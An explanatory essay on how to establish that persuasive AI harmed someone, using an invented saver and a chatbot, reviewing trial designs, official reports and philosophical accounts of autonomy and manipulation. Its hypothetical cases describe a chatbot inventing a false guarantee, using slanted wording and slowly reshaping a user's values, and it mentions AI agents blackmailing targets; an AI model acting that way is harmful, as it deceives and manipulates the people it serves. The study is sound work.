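# Measuring the autonomy of a person's decisions, and the difficulty of proving harm from persuasive AI

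## What must be shown to call AI persuasion harmful

AI persuasion is any attempt to change what a person believes or does through text, speech or images that an AI system produces. The term covers both fair attempts, such as a tutoring program talking a pupil into revising for an exam, and unfair ones, such as a scam email that a language model drafted. The audience is large, with more than a billion people using conversational AI every week, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the United Nations General Assembly established in 2025.

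Some of those people go on to make bad decisions. To say that the AI harmed them is to say several things at once, and an invented case helps to pull them apart. A saver keeps £20,000 in a low-risk bond fund. One evening she asks a chatbot whether the money could do better elsewhere, and the exchange runs for half an hour. The next day she moves all of it into a high-risk share fund. A year later the holding is worth £14,000, and her brother says that the chatbot manipulated her out of her savings. His charge contains four claims:

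1. The AI's words reached her: she read them and took them in.
2. Without those words she would have decided otherwise.
3. The change came about by a route that weakened her autonomy, meaning her ability to decide by her own values and reasoning.
4. She is worse off as a result.

Any of these can hold while the next one fails. Here are the same saver and the same two funds on six different evenings:

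| What happened | Words reached her | Decision changed | Autonomy weakened | Worse off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She had already made up her mind and wanted reassurance. The fund fell. | Yes | No | No | No (she would have lost the same money anyway) |
| The replies gave a correct account of fees, past crashes and her thirty-year horizon. She moved the money and the fund grew. | Yes | Yes | No | No |
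| The replies contained an invented deadline. She saw through it and left the money where it was. | Yes | No | No, despite the attempt | No |
| The replies gave a fair account of the risks. She moved the money and the fund fell. | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The replies contained a false guarantee. She relied on it, moved the money, and the fund happened to rise. | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The replies contained the same false guarantee. She relied on it and the fund fell. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

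Only the last evening fully supports the brother's accusation. But her bank statement would look the same after the false guarantee, the fair argument, and the evening when she had already decided.

Showing that she is "worse off" also requires comparing her £14,000 with what she would have now if the conversation had never happened, rather than with the £20,000. If a colleague would have persuaded her to buy the same fund a week later, the chatbot has cost her very little. The date of the comparison matters too, because a share fund that is down after one year may be well ahead after ten. It also matters whether the investment was a bad bet or a good bet that lost.

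### The decision nobody can observe

The counterfactual is what the same person would have decided without the AI, or with a different one. Without any chatbot, the saver might have left her money alone for years, but she might also have received the same advice from a rival company's chatbot and made the same move. In that case, the chatbot changed her decision compared with using no chatbot, but not compared with using the rival's. Anyone who claims that a chatbot changed a decision therefore has to say which comparison they mean.

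We can't observe what the woman would have decided without the conversation, because she had it. Comparing her with herself a month earlier is a poor substitute, because it mixes the chatbot's effect with the effects of everything else that happened that month, such as a rise in share prices or a talk with a friend. Comparing people who consult chatbots about investments with people who don't is no better, because those who ask were probably already restless.

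Researchers usually address this problem with random assignment. Suppose a researcher recruits 1,000 savers who all hold the low-risk fund, randomly assigns 500 to talk to the chatbot, and gives the other 500 a neutral fact sheet. Over the next month, 150 people in the chatbot group and 100 in the fact-sheet group move their money. Because assignment was random, the groups differ in age, wealth, appetite for risk and half-formed plans only by chance, and these differences tend to be smaller in larger groups. The researcher can therefore use the fact-sheet group to estimate what the chatbot group would have done if given the fact sheet instead. The difference between 30% and 20% gives an estimated average effect of ten extra movers for every hundred savers.

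This result strongly supports the second claim but is not evidence for or against the third. The chatbot could have produced ten extra movers per hundred by frightening people or by explaining compound growth unusually well. The result also doesn't show which of the 150 would have moved anyway. The size of the measured effect depends on the comparison, and the gap might vanish if a competent human adviser replaced the fact sheet.

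### Fair and unfair routes

The third claim needs a way to tell fair influence from unfair. The most explicit one comes from *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), by El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, mostly researchers at Google DeepMind. The paper treats persuasion as influence that a person can at least in theory resist. It distinguishes rational persuasion, which gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, from manipulation, which bypasses or weakens their reasoning.

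Manipulation can bypass a person's reasoning without her noticing, or it can overcome her judgement by stirring up an emotion she is aware of. Many techniques exploit ordinary mental shortcuts. People tend to feel a loss more sharply than an equal gain, so describing the bond fund as "losing £600 a year to inflation" will influence them more than describing the share fund as likely to earn more. But the inflation figure may be true, and some advisers would call this the clearest way to explain the problem. Cases like this make it hard to identify manipulation from the text alone.

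Deception is manipulation that instils a false belief, as the guarantee did. Not all manipulation is deceptive. A reply that plays on the saver's guilt about her children's future, for example, may leave her with no false belief. Coercion works through threats or other pressure that a person cannot realistically resist, and is usually open. El-Sayed and colleagues set it aside in 2024 as largely hypothetical for AI. That judgement is now somewhat dated, because AI systems can take actions as well as write. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) mentions blackmail among the things an AI agent could do to a target.

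Autonomy also needs separating from agency, which is a person's capacity to form a choice and act on it. The saver who believed the false guarantee had plenty of agency. She weighed the matter up, logged in and moved the money. What suffered was her autonomy, since the reasoning she relied on had a forged premise in it. If her bank had frozen all transfers that week, it would have been the other way round: a choice of her own that she could not carry out. (Philosophers disagree about what autonomy requires beyond this, and the disagreement changes which cases count.)

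El-Sayed and colleagues quote a common philosophical definition of manipulation as intentional and covert. That definition is hard to apply here, because it is far from clear that a language model intends anything, and the company behind it may never have wanted the saver to buy shares. Their own definition describes outputs, so it requires no proof of motive. An output is manipulative if it is likely to shape someone's behaviour, beliefs or preferences, does so by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, and is likely to degrade the person's decision-making.

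But the definition doesn't settle the third claim, because it classifies messages and the third claim is about what happened in the saver's mind. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that real exchanges mix the two kinds of persuasion. For example, a fitness coach may cite sound research on exercise and shame the client about his body in the same session. If the chatbot gave the saver nine good reasons and one false guarantee, the transcript would prove that there was a manipulative output, and a good trial might prove that the conversation as a whole persuades people. But the nine good reasons alone could have persuaded her. To test this, a researcher would have to give one group only the honest replies and another group the same replies with the guarantee added. Even that would show the guarantee's effect on the group without establishing whether it changed her decision.

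### Process harm and outcome harm

If all four claims are this hard to establish together, one response is to require fewer of them. El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm. An outcome harm is a loss, such as the missing £6,000, that a person suffers because a manipulative attempt changed a belief or an action. A process harm is the wrong done by the attempt itself.

On their account, rational persuasion does no process harm but can lead to outcome harm. In one of their examples, an AI system uses fair arguments to persuade someone to eat a healthier diet, and the person then develops an eating disorder. In another, a person follows good advice and gives a child a nutritious meal, with no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. Manipulation always involves process harm and may also lead to outcome harm. They add that sound arguments don't count as rational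 persuasion, and shade into disguised manipulation, when the listener can't follow the language or technical vocabulary. This matters for financial advice, where an explanation of Sharpe ratios and drawdowns might be accurate but still fail this test if the listener has only ever owned a bond fund.

Whether a failed attempt, such as the invented deadline, is a process harm depends on how broadly the term is read. Their definition of a manipulative output depends on its likely effect, so the deadline qualifies whether or not the saver falls for it. But their description of process harm requires that a person's reasoning actually be bypassed or countered, and hers wasn't. The broad reading is more useful for discussing evidence. It treats the attempt as a wrong whether or not it succeeds, much as a lie is still a lie when nobody believes it. The narrow reading allows one to say that she was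 wronged but not harmed. On either reading, the wrong is only *pro tanto*, meaning that it counts against the act but other considerations can outweigh it.

El-Sayed and colleagues focus on process for several reasons. Outcomes depend on the person, because advice to count calories helps one user and endangers another who is already underweight. Outcomes also have many other causes, which makes them harder to attribute to the AI. And manipulation raises the odds of a bad choice, so less of it should mean fewer bad outcomes. This last reason is plausible, but it is based on how manipulation works rather than on a measured rate. They also claim wide consensus that process harms are harms, which is true of manipulation in the abstract but much less true of particular messages, as with the inflation figure.

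To show a process harm, the brother needs only the transcript and a defensible standard for reading it. He can drop the second and fourth claims, but his complaint is then about how the chatbot treated his sister and does not cover the £6,000.

### Where the official assessments stand

Bengio and colleagues published their review of the evidence in February 2026, with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. They describe manipulation as influencing someone, in pursuit of a goal, without that person's full awareness or understanding. A saver who knows that a reply is playing on her fear, and gives in to it, is a victim of manipulation under El-Sayed and colleagues' 2024 definition but arguably not under this one. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

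They find substantial laboratory evidence that AI can change people's minds. In one experiment, people's beliefs about trivia answers shifted by 17 percentage points after they talked with an AI system, and by 9 after they talked with another human. Outside the laboratory, they find limited systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread, or more effective than what humans write. They give some reasons why the results might differ. Getting a message in front of people often costs more than writing it, people in ordinary life come across competing views, and being wrong has worse consequences for them. The saver had £20,000 at stake, whereas a participant who changes an answer on a questionnaire risks nothing.

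Some of the reassuring findings are weaker evidence than they seem because they concern only public posts. AI companies that investigated influence operations on their own systems found little sign that people had shared the material widely, and only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is classified as AI-generated. Neither finding would cover a private half-hour conversation with a chatbot about a bond fund, and Bengio and colleagues note that many companies have begun to place sponsored content in chatbot conversations.

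They say it remains unknown how AI manipulation works, how well its effects hold up under realistic conditions, and whether AI systems can instil false beliefs as readily as true ones. Ethics also limits the research, since no reputable researcher would manipulate people out of their real savings for an experiment. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is more confident about true and false beliefs, stating that false claims proved as persuasive as true ones. That passage is about models optimised for persuasion, so it seems the question could still be open for ordinary chatbots.

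Bengio and colleagues devote a chapter to autonomy, which they describe as a capacity for self-rule. It has two parts, authenticity (a person's values and motives are their own) and agency (the opportunity, ability and freedom to act on a choice). Both depend on competence, meaning understanding, planning and self-regulation. For the saver's decision to be autonomous, her wish for higher returns would have to be her own, she would have to be free to move the money or leave it, and she would have to understand how far a share fund can fall.

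The chapter's firmest numbers mostly measure competence, meaning the skills and habits that go into deciding well. In one clinical study, doctors' ability to detect tumours unaided had dropped by 6% three months after AI support was introduced. In another study, of 666 people, heavier users of AI tools scored lower on a self-assessment of critical-thinking habits, though the causation could run in either direction. In an experiment with 2,784 participants, people corrected an AI system's mistakes less often when doing so took extra effort. None of these results establishes whether a particular decision was the person's own, because a saver whose skills have slipped a little can still make a choice that is entirely hers. Bengio and colleagues attribute this gap in the evidence partly to the lack of an agreed definition of autonomy in human-AI interaction, and partly to outside researchers'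 limited access to real conversations.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* followed on 1 July. The United Nations (2026) lists seven domains for its findings, one of which has autonomy in its title. The text under that title does not define the word, and most of it deals with neglected languages, child safety, AI companions and mental health. The closest it comes to the saver's case is a warning that conversational systems designed for engagement can encourage overreliance and make people easier to manipulate.

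Elsewhere, the panel says the main source of harm is how companies design and deploy these systems, rather than individual outputs. On that view, the brother should read the transcript and also ask what the developers optimised the chatbot for. The panel is not entirely consistent about what counts as evidence of influence. In one place it refers to documented cases of deepfakes heavily influencing elections, but in another it reports that experts dispute how far AI interference explains such cases, which is a dispute about the second claim, applied to an electorate instead of a saver.

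In its list of evidence gaps, the panel describes the evidence on autonomy as "still emerging". It says the existing evidence captures snapshots (engagement figures, documented harms, case studies) and misses how effects build up over time. The saver's single evening is one such snapshot. Someone who had consulted the same chatbot about money every week for two years would be a harder case. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that persuasion over long interactions can proceed in steps too small to notice, so the transcript of the last evening before the transfer might look harmless. According to Bengio and colleagues, studies that follow people long enough to detect such gradual change are only beginning to appear.

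## What philosophers mean by an autonomous decision

When the brother says that the chatbot weakened his sister's autonomy, he assumes that some decisions are her own and others are not. Philosophers have disagreed for more than fifty years about what makes a decision a person's own. Depending on which answer an investigator accepts, he or she would examine what the sister thinks of her own motives, how she came to have them, what she would have done with other information, or the circumstances she lives in.

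All of these theories concern personal autonomy, which people can have or lack in any part of their lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* distinguishes personal autonomy from moral autonomy, the capacity to impose the moral law on oneself, which Kant put at the centre of ethics. A saver could put everything into tobacco shares and be autonomous in the personal sense, even if the purchase were immoral.

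Prunkl (2023), in *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, divides personal autonomy into authenticity and agency, as Bengio and colleagues do. For Prunkl, authenticity requires that a person's beliefs and values not come from manipulation or another distorting influence. Agency requires meaningful options, so a capable saver whose bank sells only one fund would lack some agency. Deception damages authenticity, as do repeated recommendations that teach people to want whatever is on offer. Lost opportunities, surveillance, and skills that fade because a machine does the work all damage agency.

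The saver was free to move her money or leave it, so the brother's complaint is about authenticity. But defining authenticity as the absence of manipulation doesn't help him recognise manipulation. Prunkl accepts this and says that anyone who wants to protect authenticity must first decide which outside influences are permissible.

### Endorsing one's own motives

The best-known theory concerns how a person's desires fit together. Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, calls a desire to do something a first-order desire, and a desire about one's own desires a second-order desire. He uses "will" to mean the first-order desire that moves a person to act.

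Someone can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt's example is a doctor who treats drug addicts and would like to feel their craving to understand them better, but has no wish to take the drug. Frankfurt is more concerned with a stronger attitude, which he calls a second-order volition. To have one is to want a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. He calls a creature with no second-order volitions a "wanton". A wanton may reason expertly about how to get what it wants, but it doesn't care which of its desires it acts on.

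Frankfurt was writing about free will and personhood, and later philosophers adapted his account into a theory of autonomy. Suppose the saver moved her money mainly because she envied a colleague who had got rich, and she despises that envy. Her will was not free, because she acted on a desire she didn't want to act on. Her will would have been free if she had moved the money because she wanted a comfortable retirement and was happy to act on that desire.

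To apply this, an investigator has to find out which desire moved her and whether she wanted it to. Frankfurt gives reasons to distrust the obvious method, which is to ask her. He allows that people have desires they are unaware of, and that they can be wrong about what they want. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, Frankfurt (2005) adds that people identify with their own motives by default, so effortlessly that they rarely notice, and that even weary resignation to a motive counts as identifying with it. Most people who have just made a decision will therefore say that they stand behind it, so a "yes" from the saver gives the investigator little information, and less than a "no" would.

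Another objection, which Peeters sets out in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, is that Frankfurt gives second-order desires more authority without explaining where they get it. The saver's contempt for envy may be something her parents drilled into her, and the envy may be more truly her own. Christman, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, gives the example of Thomas Hardy's Jude, who loves his cousin Sue while still married to someone else. When Jude reflects, he tells himself that he feels only a friend's concern, but his cold sweats and fits of jealousy are better evidence of what he wants.

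One could require the saver to endorse her second-order desire too, but then the same question arises about the desire that does the endorsing, and so on. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) distinguishes two ways of stopping this regress. Frankfurt holds that the present structure of a person's attitudes can settle whether her decision is autonomous. Gerald Dworkin, Christman and Alfred Mele hold that how she came to have those attitudes also matters.

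Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy*, keeps the idea that a person is autonomous only when she identifies with the influences that motivate her, and adds procedural constraints on how she comes to identify with them. These rule out interference that makes the process alien to her. An investigator who follows Dworkin needs to know whether the saver endorses the influences on her decision and how she came to endorse them, including whether anyone deceived or pressured her. Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, argues that meeting both conditions is still not enough for autonomy.

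### How the motive came about

*Autonomy and History* (Weimer, 2014) describes a common view among autonomy theorists that a desire is autonomous only if it has the right sort of history. Christman proposed an influential version in 1991, quoted in *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele, 1993), with three conditions. First, the person did not resist the development of the desire when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had. Second, nothing that inhibits self-reflection explains her lack of resistance. Third, her reflection is minimally rational and free of self-deception.

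Mele noticed that the rationality requirement covers only reflection on how the desire developed. Someone could therefore have formed a desire sensibly years ago, lost the ability to think clearly since, and still meet the requirement. Christman told him in correspondence that he also wanted to require the person to be rational now.

In his later text, Christman asks what a person would think of the desire itself, given its history. He imagines a revolutionary who discovers that she is devoted to the cause only because someone once kidnapped and tortured her, and that she had suppressed the memory. If she would disown her devotion on learning this, her autonomy is in doubt. By contrast, a man who thinks his parents were too strict can still be autonomous, in Christman's view, if he accepts the character they gave him.

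So the investigator should tell the saver how her wish to buy shares arose, including what the company trained the chatbot to do, and then look for what Christman calls alienation. An alienated person feels bad about the desire, has weakened or conflicted motivation, feels that the desire constrains her like an outside force, and wants to be rid of it. Researchers could turn that list into questions, and some psychological questionnaires already ask whether people feel pressured or controlled. To separate alienation from ordinary regret, somebody would have to ask the saver before the fund fell, because a year later, with £6,000 gone, she will feel bad about the purchase however she came to make it.

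Asking a person about a decision can also change how she feels about it. Christman describes a woman who tells her husband at breakfast that she has been reconsidering the value of their marriage. Even if she has decided to stay, the announcement shakes the marriage. Likewise, a saver who hears in detail how a chatbot steered her may turn against a decision she had been content with, and it would be hard to say whether she was already alienated from the decision or became so because of what she heard. Christman's condition concerns how she would feel after undistorted reflection, which no actual interview quite reproduces. Prunkl nevertheless concludes from Christman's theory that observing what users do is not enough, and that researchers need to test whether users endorse their decisions after a chance to reflect critically.

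Mele's own theory, in *Autonomous Agents* (1995), starts from an example of two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works relentlessly because over many years she came to value hard work. Beth is more easygoing until her dean hires brainwashers, who secretly give her Ann's values overnight. The two now have the same psychological structure, and each endorses her devotion to work. Mele concludes that Ann is autonomous in this respect and Beth is not, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacity to control her own mental life. To apply Mele's theory to the saver, one would ask whether her new attitude to risk came through her own thinking or bypassed it. Her half-hour of typed argument was very different from brainwashing, since she read every reply and could have disagreed with any of them.

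In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) apply the historical view to people who use AI for decisions over months or years. They argue that theories like Frankfurt's assume the values a person holds at the moment of choice are authentic. They propose, as a basic condition, that a change in values is authentic only if the person could in principle become aware of it, because otherwise she has no chance to judge whether it fits with who she is. This gives an investigator a fairly definite task, which is to record the saver's attitudes at intervals and ask whether she has noticed them change. That wouldn't be sufficient, though, because somebody can notice a change and still be unable to tell whether it was an improvement.

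### Reasons and circumstances

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), consider how the saver's decision would have varied if she had reached it in the same way but faced different reasons. Their subject is moral responsibility, but other writers have applied the idea to autonomy. Her decision was reasons-responsive if she would have recognised reasons in an intelligible pattern and acted on at least one good reason to do otherwise. For example, she should have been able to recognise a 5% annual fee as a reason to stay in bonds. Fischer and Ravizza also require that the process be her own, so her history matters too.

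Measuring this means presenting people with alternatives. A researcher could randomly vary the fee in a trial and see whether fewer savers buy when it is high. The researcher would learn whether savers in general respond to fees, but not whether this saver did. Asking her what she would have done at a different fee invites her to guess.

Deception can leave a person's responsiveness to reasons intact. A saver who responds well to reasons will respond to a false guarantee as she would to a true one if she can't tell them apart. Anyone who thinks deception weakens autonomy therefore needs a separate requirement about the truth of a person's information. Christman includes access to minimally accurate information among the ordinary competences of an autonomous person.

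Relational theorists think these accounts focus too narrowly on what goes on in one person's head. In *Personal Autonomy in Society* (2006), Marina Oshana discusses people who willingly submit to someone else's complete control, such as a contented slave. Dworkin had accepted that such a person could be autonomous. Oshana disagrees because someone else has the final say over the slave's life, however well the slave's desires fit together. She argues that autonomy requires an adequate range of options and security against domination, as well as reflection.

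In *Three Dimensions of Autonomy* (2014), Catriona Mackenzie distinguishes self-determination (having freedoms and opportunities), self-governance (having the competence and authentic values to direct oneself) and self-authorisation. Self-authorisation means regarding oneself as entitled to decide and answerable for the decision, with enough self-respect and social recognition to sustain that attitude. A saver who has come to believe she isn't clever enough to understand money, and who does whatever a chatbot suggests, might endorse her own deference and still lack self-authorisation.

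Earlier theories of autonomy were criticized as individualistic, and philosophers have mostly replied, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that social ties and self-direction are compatible. For an investigator applying relational theories, the chat transcript is the wrong place to start, because these theories depend on facts about the saver's life, such as whether she had other sources of advice and whether anyone would have punished her for ignoring the chatbot. Such facts usually change slowly, so relational theories are more useful for assessing years of dependence on a chatbot than one evening's transfer.

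### Four accounts of manipulation

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, just as they disagree about autonomy, and they can disagree about whether the same sentence is manipulative. The brother would therefore face a similar problem if he tried to show that the chatbot manipulated his sister instead of arguing about her autonomy.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, in *Technology, Autonomy, and Manipulation* (2019), define manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally and covertly steers a person's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides. Establishing manipulation requires evidence of what the manipulator intended and what the target failed to notice. Like the definition that Bengio and colleagues use, this one does not easily cover an open guilt trip, which many people would still call manipulative.

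Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) defines manipulation as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions depart from what the manipulator considers ideal for them, for instance by causing a false belief or a fear out of proportion to the danger. The attempt need not be secret. A zealot who sincerely passes on a falsehood is not manipulating anyone, because he thinks he is improving their beliefs. To apply this definition, an investigator needs to know what the influencer considered true and appropriate, which is an odd thing to ask about a language model.

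In *(Online) Manipulation* (2022), Michael Klenk defines manipulation by carelessness rather than by an intention to mislead. Someone manipulates another person when he aims to get her to do, think or feel something, and disregards whether his method reveals to her the reasons she has for it. A company that trains a chatbot to increase sales, and never checks whether its replies inform anyone, fits this description well even if it doesn't intend to deceive. The relevant evidence is then the training objective and the company's internal tests. The definition's drawback is its breadth, since it also covers a good deal of ordinary advertising, and an adviser who chases commission but happens to give excellent reasons.

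Anne Barnhill's definition in *What Is Manipulation?* (2014) also considers the target's self-interest. Barnhill defines manipulation as directly influencing someone so that she falls short of the ideals for belief, desire or emotion, in a way that is typically or probably not in her interest. The definition doesn't mention motive, but an investigator using it must judge what is good for the saver, which the other three definitions don't require.

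The saver's case shows how far these accounts diverge. One evening, the chatbot tells her that the share fund is guaranteed never to fall below what she pays in. The model made this up. The company trained it to increase transfers and never checked its accuracy, but nobody there wanted it to lie. Another evening, the chatbot tells her truthfully that her bonds are "losing £600 a year to inflation". Company staff had tested several true wordings and kept the one that moved the most money. She doesn't notice the effect of the wording, but when her brother explains it the next morning, she says she would do the same again. The shares also suit her thirty-year horizon.

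| Account | False guarantee | True but alarming wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frankfurt | Her own decision, since she is content to act on her wish for a safe gain | Her own decision, if she is content to act on alarm |
| Christman | Not her own, since she would disown it on learning how it arose | Her own, since she knows how it arose and stands by it |
| Fischer and Ravizza | Responsive to reasons, since the truth would have stopped her | Responsive, if a warning about crashes would have stopped her |
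| Oshana | Depends on her circumstances as well as the conversation | Depends on her circumstances as well as the conversation |
| Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum | Not manipulation, since nobody intended the deception | Manipulation, since staff chose the wording for its unnoticed pull |
| Noggle | Not manipulation, since nobody tried to give her a false belief | Manipulation only if staff thought the alarm excessive |
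| Klenk | Manipulation | Manipulation |
| Barnhill | Manipulation | Probably not, since the move suits her |

Frankfurt and Christman disagree about the guarantee because the problem is her belief about the fund, and Frankfurt examines only her motives. Adding a requirement of accurate information would easily fill this gap in his account.

The disagreement about manipulation is harder to resolve. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition counts a true statement that left the saver satisfied as manipulation, but not a false guarantee that could ruin her. A defender can reply that the false guarantee was negligent, which is bad enough without also calling it manipulation. That seems fair as philosophy, but a study that counted only intentional manipulation would leave out some of the most damaging replies. El-Sayed and colleagues classify outputs by their likely effect, so their definition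 includes the guarantee. None of these definitions can be applied using the transcript alone. Depending on the definition, whoever applies it also needs the company's records, knowledge of the saver's interests or a forecast of the effect.

### When the influence produces the approval

Christman's verdict on the alarming wording depends on what the saver said the next morning. Now suppose she has talked to the chatbot about money every week for two years. The company trained it to sell shares, so it has praised her whenever she sounded bold and changed the subject whenever she sounded careful, but it has told her nothing false. She now sees her old caution as cowardice. She is proud of moving her savings, and when her brother shows her the full two years of transcripts, she is grateful to the chatbot for helping her grow.

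She easily passes Frankfurt's test. But the influence that produced the desire also produced her approval of it, so her approval can't be independent evidence that the desire is hers. Hyun (1999), in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, argues that appealing to higher levels of desire never solves this, because indoctrination and manipulation can reach those levels too. Cyr (2018), in *Carving a Life From Legacy*, considers an agent whom others have manipulated into a terrible act and into wanting to be moved by the desire behind it. Few people would call that agent free, and Cyr takes this to suggest that freedom depends partly on how someone came to act.

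Frankfurt's answer, which many readers find hard to accept, is that a person becomes responsible for her character by taking responsibility for it, whether or not she caused it. Her responsibility depends on her present effort to define and manage herself, not on how her character formed. He accepts that causes outside a person's control, or even chance, might bring her desires into harmony, and he thinks she would then have all the freedom anyone could reasonably hope for.

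Frankfurt's earlier view was a little more demanding. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon recounts Frankfurt's example of a willing addict, who is glad to act on his craving. The addict acts freely but lacks free will, because the desire he acts on only happens to be one he wants to act on. By that standard, we would ask whether the saver could still have kept her bonds if she had wanted to.

The best argument for Frankfurt's view is that nobody chose their first values. Parents, schools and friends instilled those values, along with the habits of reflection that people later use to approve of them. If people could not be autonomous when their values came from outside, nobody would be autonomous. So anyone who thinks the two-year saver has lost some autonomy must explain how the chatbot's influence differs from that of a persuasive aunt.

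Hyun says that authentic values have a history free of coercion and manipulation. This is plausible, but it is circular if manipulation means whatever undermines authentic choice. Avoiding the circularity requires an independent definition of manipulation, and the table shows that there is no agreement on one. Mele would ask whether the chatbot bypassed her capacities, and it is hard to say that it did when she spent two years exercising them in conversation.

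Christman answers that the reflection must not itself be the product of distorting factors, such as drugs that prevent concentration, torture, intimidation, and schooling that leaves people unable to raise questions. He describes these factors as guaranteeing a particular result, whereas a chatbot at most makes approval more likely. If it raised the chance that she would approve of her new boldness from 40% to 70%, Christman's wording would apparently not count it as distorting, although a company could sway a great many people with an effect of that size. If anything that shifts the odds counted as distorting, the aunt's influence would count too. Christman concedes that everyone's self-reflection is distorted in systematic ways and that the condition needs refining.

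Buijsman and colleagues worry more about this kind of slow change than about manipulation of a single act. A person can often recover by setting the AI system aside if her values have stayed the same. If they have changed, she has to work out which ones are authentic, and the part of her that likes the new ones will resist.

Researchers could reduce the problem by collecting evidence from before the influence began. If the saver had written down in the first week which changes in herself she would welcome and which would worry her, researchers could check her later approval against those standards. But her earlier standards don't automatically override her later ones. People who go to university or have children often end up with values they would once have found alarming, and we don't usually think they have lost their autonomy. A conflict between her earlier and later standards is a reason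 to examine how the change happened, but it doesn't by itself show which standards are her own.

### Preferences made while choosing

The brother's complaint also assumes that his sister already had a preference that the chatbot could interfere with. Psychologists have given reasons to doubt this. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of gambles with similar expected values. One gamble in each pair gave a high chance of a modest prize, and the other a low chance of a large one. In an invented example, one gamble gives a 90% chance of £10 and the other a 10% chance of £90, so each is worth £9 on average.

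Many people chose a gamble with a likely small win over one with an unlikely large win, but put a higher price on the second when asked to price each gamble separately. Lichtenstein and Slovic argued that people setting a price start from the size of the prize and adjust too little for the odds, whereas people choosing between gambles give the odds more weight. They later found the same pattern among gamblers playing with their own money in a Las Vegas casino, so low stakes don't explain it. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic concluded more generally that people often form their preferences while answering, and that the method of asking affects which preferences they form.

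The saver, for example, might have chosen a bond fund if her bank's form had asked her to pick one, but valued a share fund more highly if it had asked what each was worth to her. No chatbot would have been involved in either case, and we would have no more reason to treat one answer than the other as what she really wanted.

This undermines the assumption that, on an evening without the chatbot, her decision would have revealed her uninfluenced preference. The form, the newspaper or her brother would have helped to construct her preference that evening. There is still a counterfactual, because she would have done one thing or another without the chatbot, and a randomised trial can still estimate the average effect of talking to it. But showing that the AI changed her decision does not by itself show that it moved her away from a preference that was her own.

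People construct some preferences on the spot more than others. Almost everyone prefers £20 to £10 however they are asked, but preferences can reverse with the way the question is asked when people have to trade off unlike things, such as the odds of winning against the size of the prize. A researcher can test for this by asking about the same choice in several fair ways before the AI conversation. A saver who chooses bonds every time, and shares after the conversation, had a stable preference to change, but one whose earlier answers varied with the wording did not.

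Even if she has no settled view of the two funds, she may also have firm, more general values, such as wanting above all not to lose the money for her daughter's education. Frankfurt emphasises that people can't help caring about some things and can't stop by deciding to. If an influence led her to act against such a concern, as the false guarantee might, we could criticise it without assuming that she already preferred one of the funds.

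A more radical reply is to compare how people construct their preferences, rather than the preferences themselves. If people must construct a preference as they choose, they can do it with accurate information and time to think, or under invented deadlines. This approach fits Dworkin's and Christman's theories better than Frankfurt's, because the first two already include conditions on the process. But it also brings back the dispute about which methods are fair, so the use of the alarming inflation figure remains as contested as before.

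### Degrees and thresholds

Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), say that an autonomous action is intentional, rests on understanding, and is free from controlling influences. Understanding and freedom from control come in degrees, so autonomy does too, and much of the difficulty in measuring it comes from treating it as all or nothing. Doctors need a patient to be autonomous enough, which doesn't require understanding everything or being free of every influence, such as a worried spouse's. Ordinary decisions about money or housing supply a rough standard for what is enough.

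Buijsman and colleagues point out that a person can also lose autonomy in a domain where she relies on AI while keeping it elsewhere, and that the loss is sometimes worthwhile. For example, a programmer who can no longer write certain code unaided may achieve more of her goals with an AI assistant. They are much more concerned about people losing control over their values.

On this view, people can judge clear cases of autonomy while disagreeing about borderline ones, as courts and hospitals regularly do with other vague concepts. For example, a saver who relied on a false guarantee, and would be horrified to learn the truth, made a less autonomous decision than one who received a fair account of the risks. Frankfurt's theory is the main one that doesn't support this judgment, but even his followers can say that someone lied to the first saver.

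The weakness of this reply is that AI persuasion produces many borderline cases. A chatbot that lies about guarantees is easy to condemn, and the company has good reason to fix it. True but slanted wording and two years of encouragement are harder to judge, and the theories disagree about them. Dividing the question into parts helps somewhat. For example, the definition of "situational disempowerment" that researchers have applied to real conversations treats beliefs, value judgments and actions separately, so researchers can reach a finding about false beliefs without first settling on a theory of authentic values.

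Setting a threshold also means deciding what the concept of autonomy is for. Baumann (2008) argues that a theory of autonomy should describe a condition worth having and also serve the roles that the concept plays in political, moral, legal and personal life. Those roles may call for different thresholds. A regulator deciding whether a company may test alarming wordings on a million savers can act on a modest loss of autonomy, because the effect adds up across them. A brother who wants to overrule his sister's own account of her decision needs a much greater loss to justify it. Christman argues that people in general know themselves less well than theories of autonomy tend to assume, but that it is still important to treat them as the ones who speak for their own values.

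## Scales and tests that try to measure autonomy

Most measures of autonomy rely on what people say about themselves. Researchers ask people to rate how true each statement on a list is of them, then add up the ratings. Clinicians instead test whether a person can reason about their decision, and some laboratory psychologists measure the timing of people's perceptions of their own actions. Anyone using these methods has to show that they measure autonomy and not something similar, such as self-confidence.

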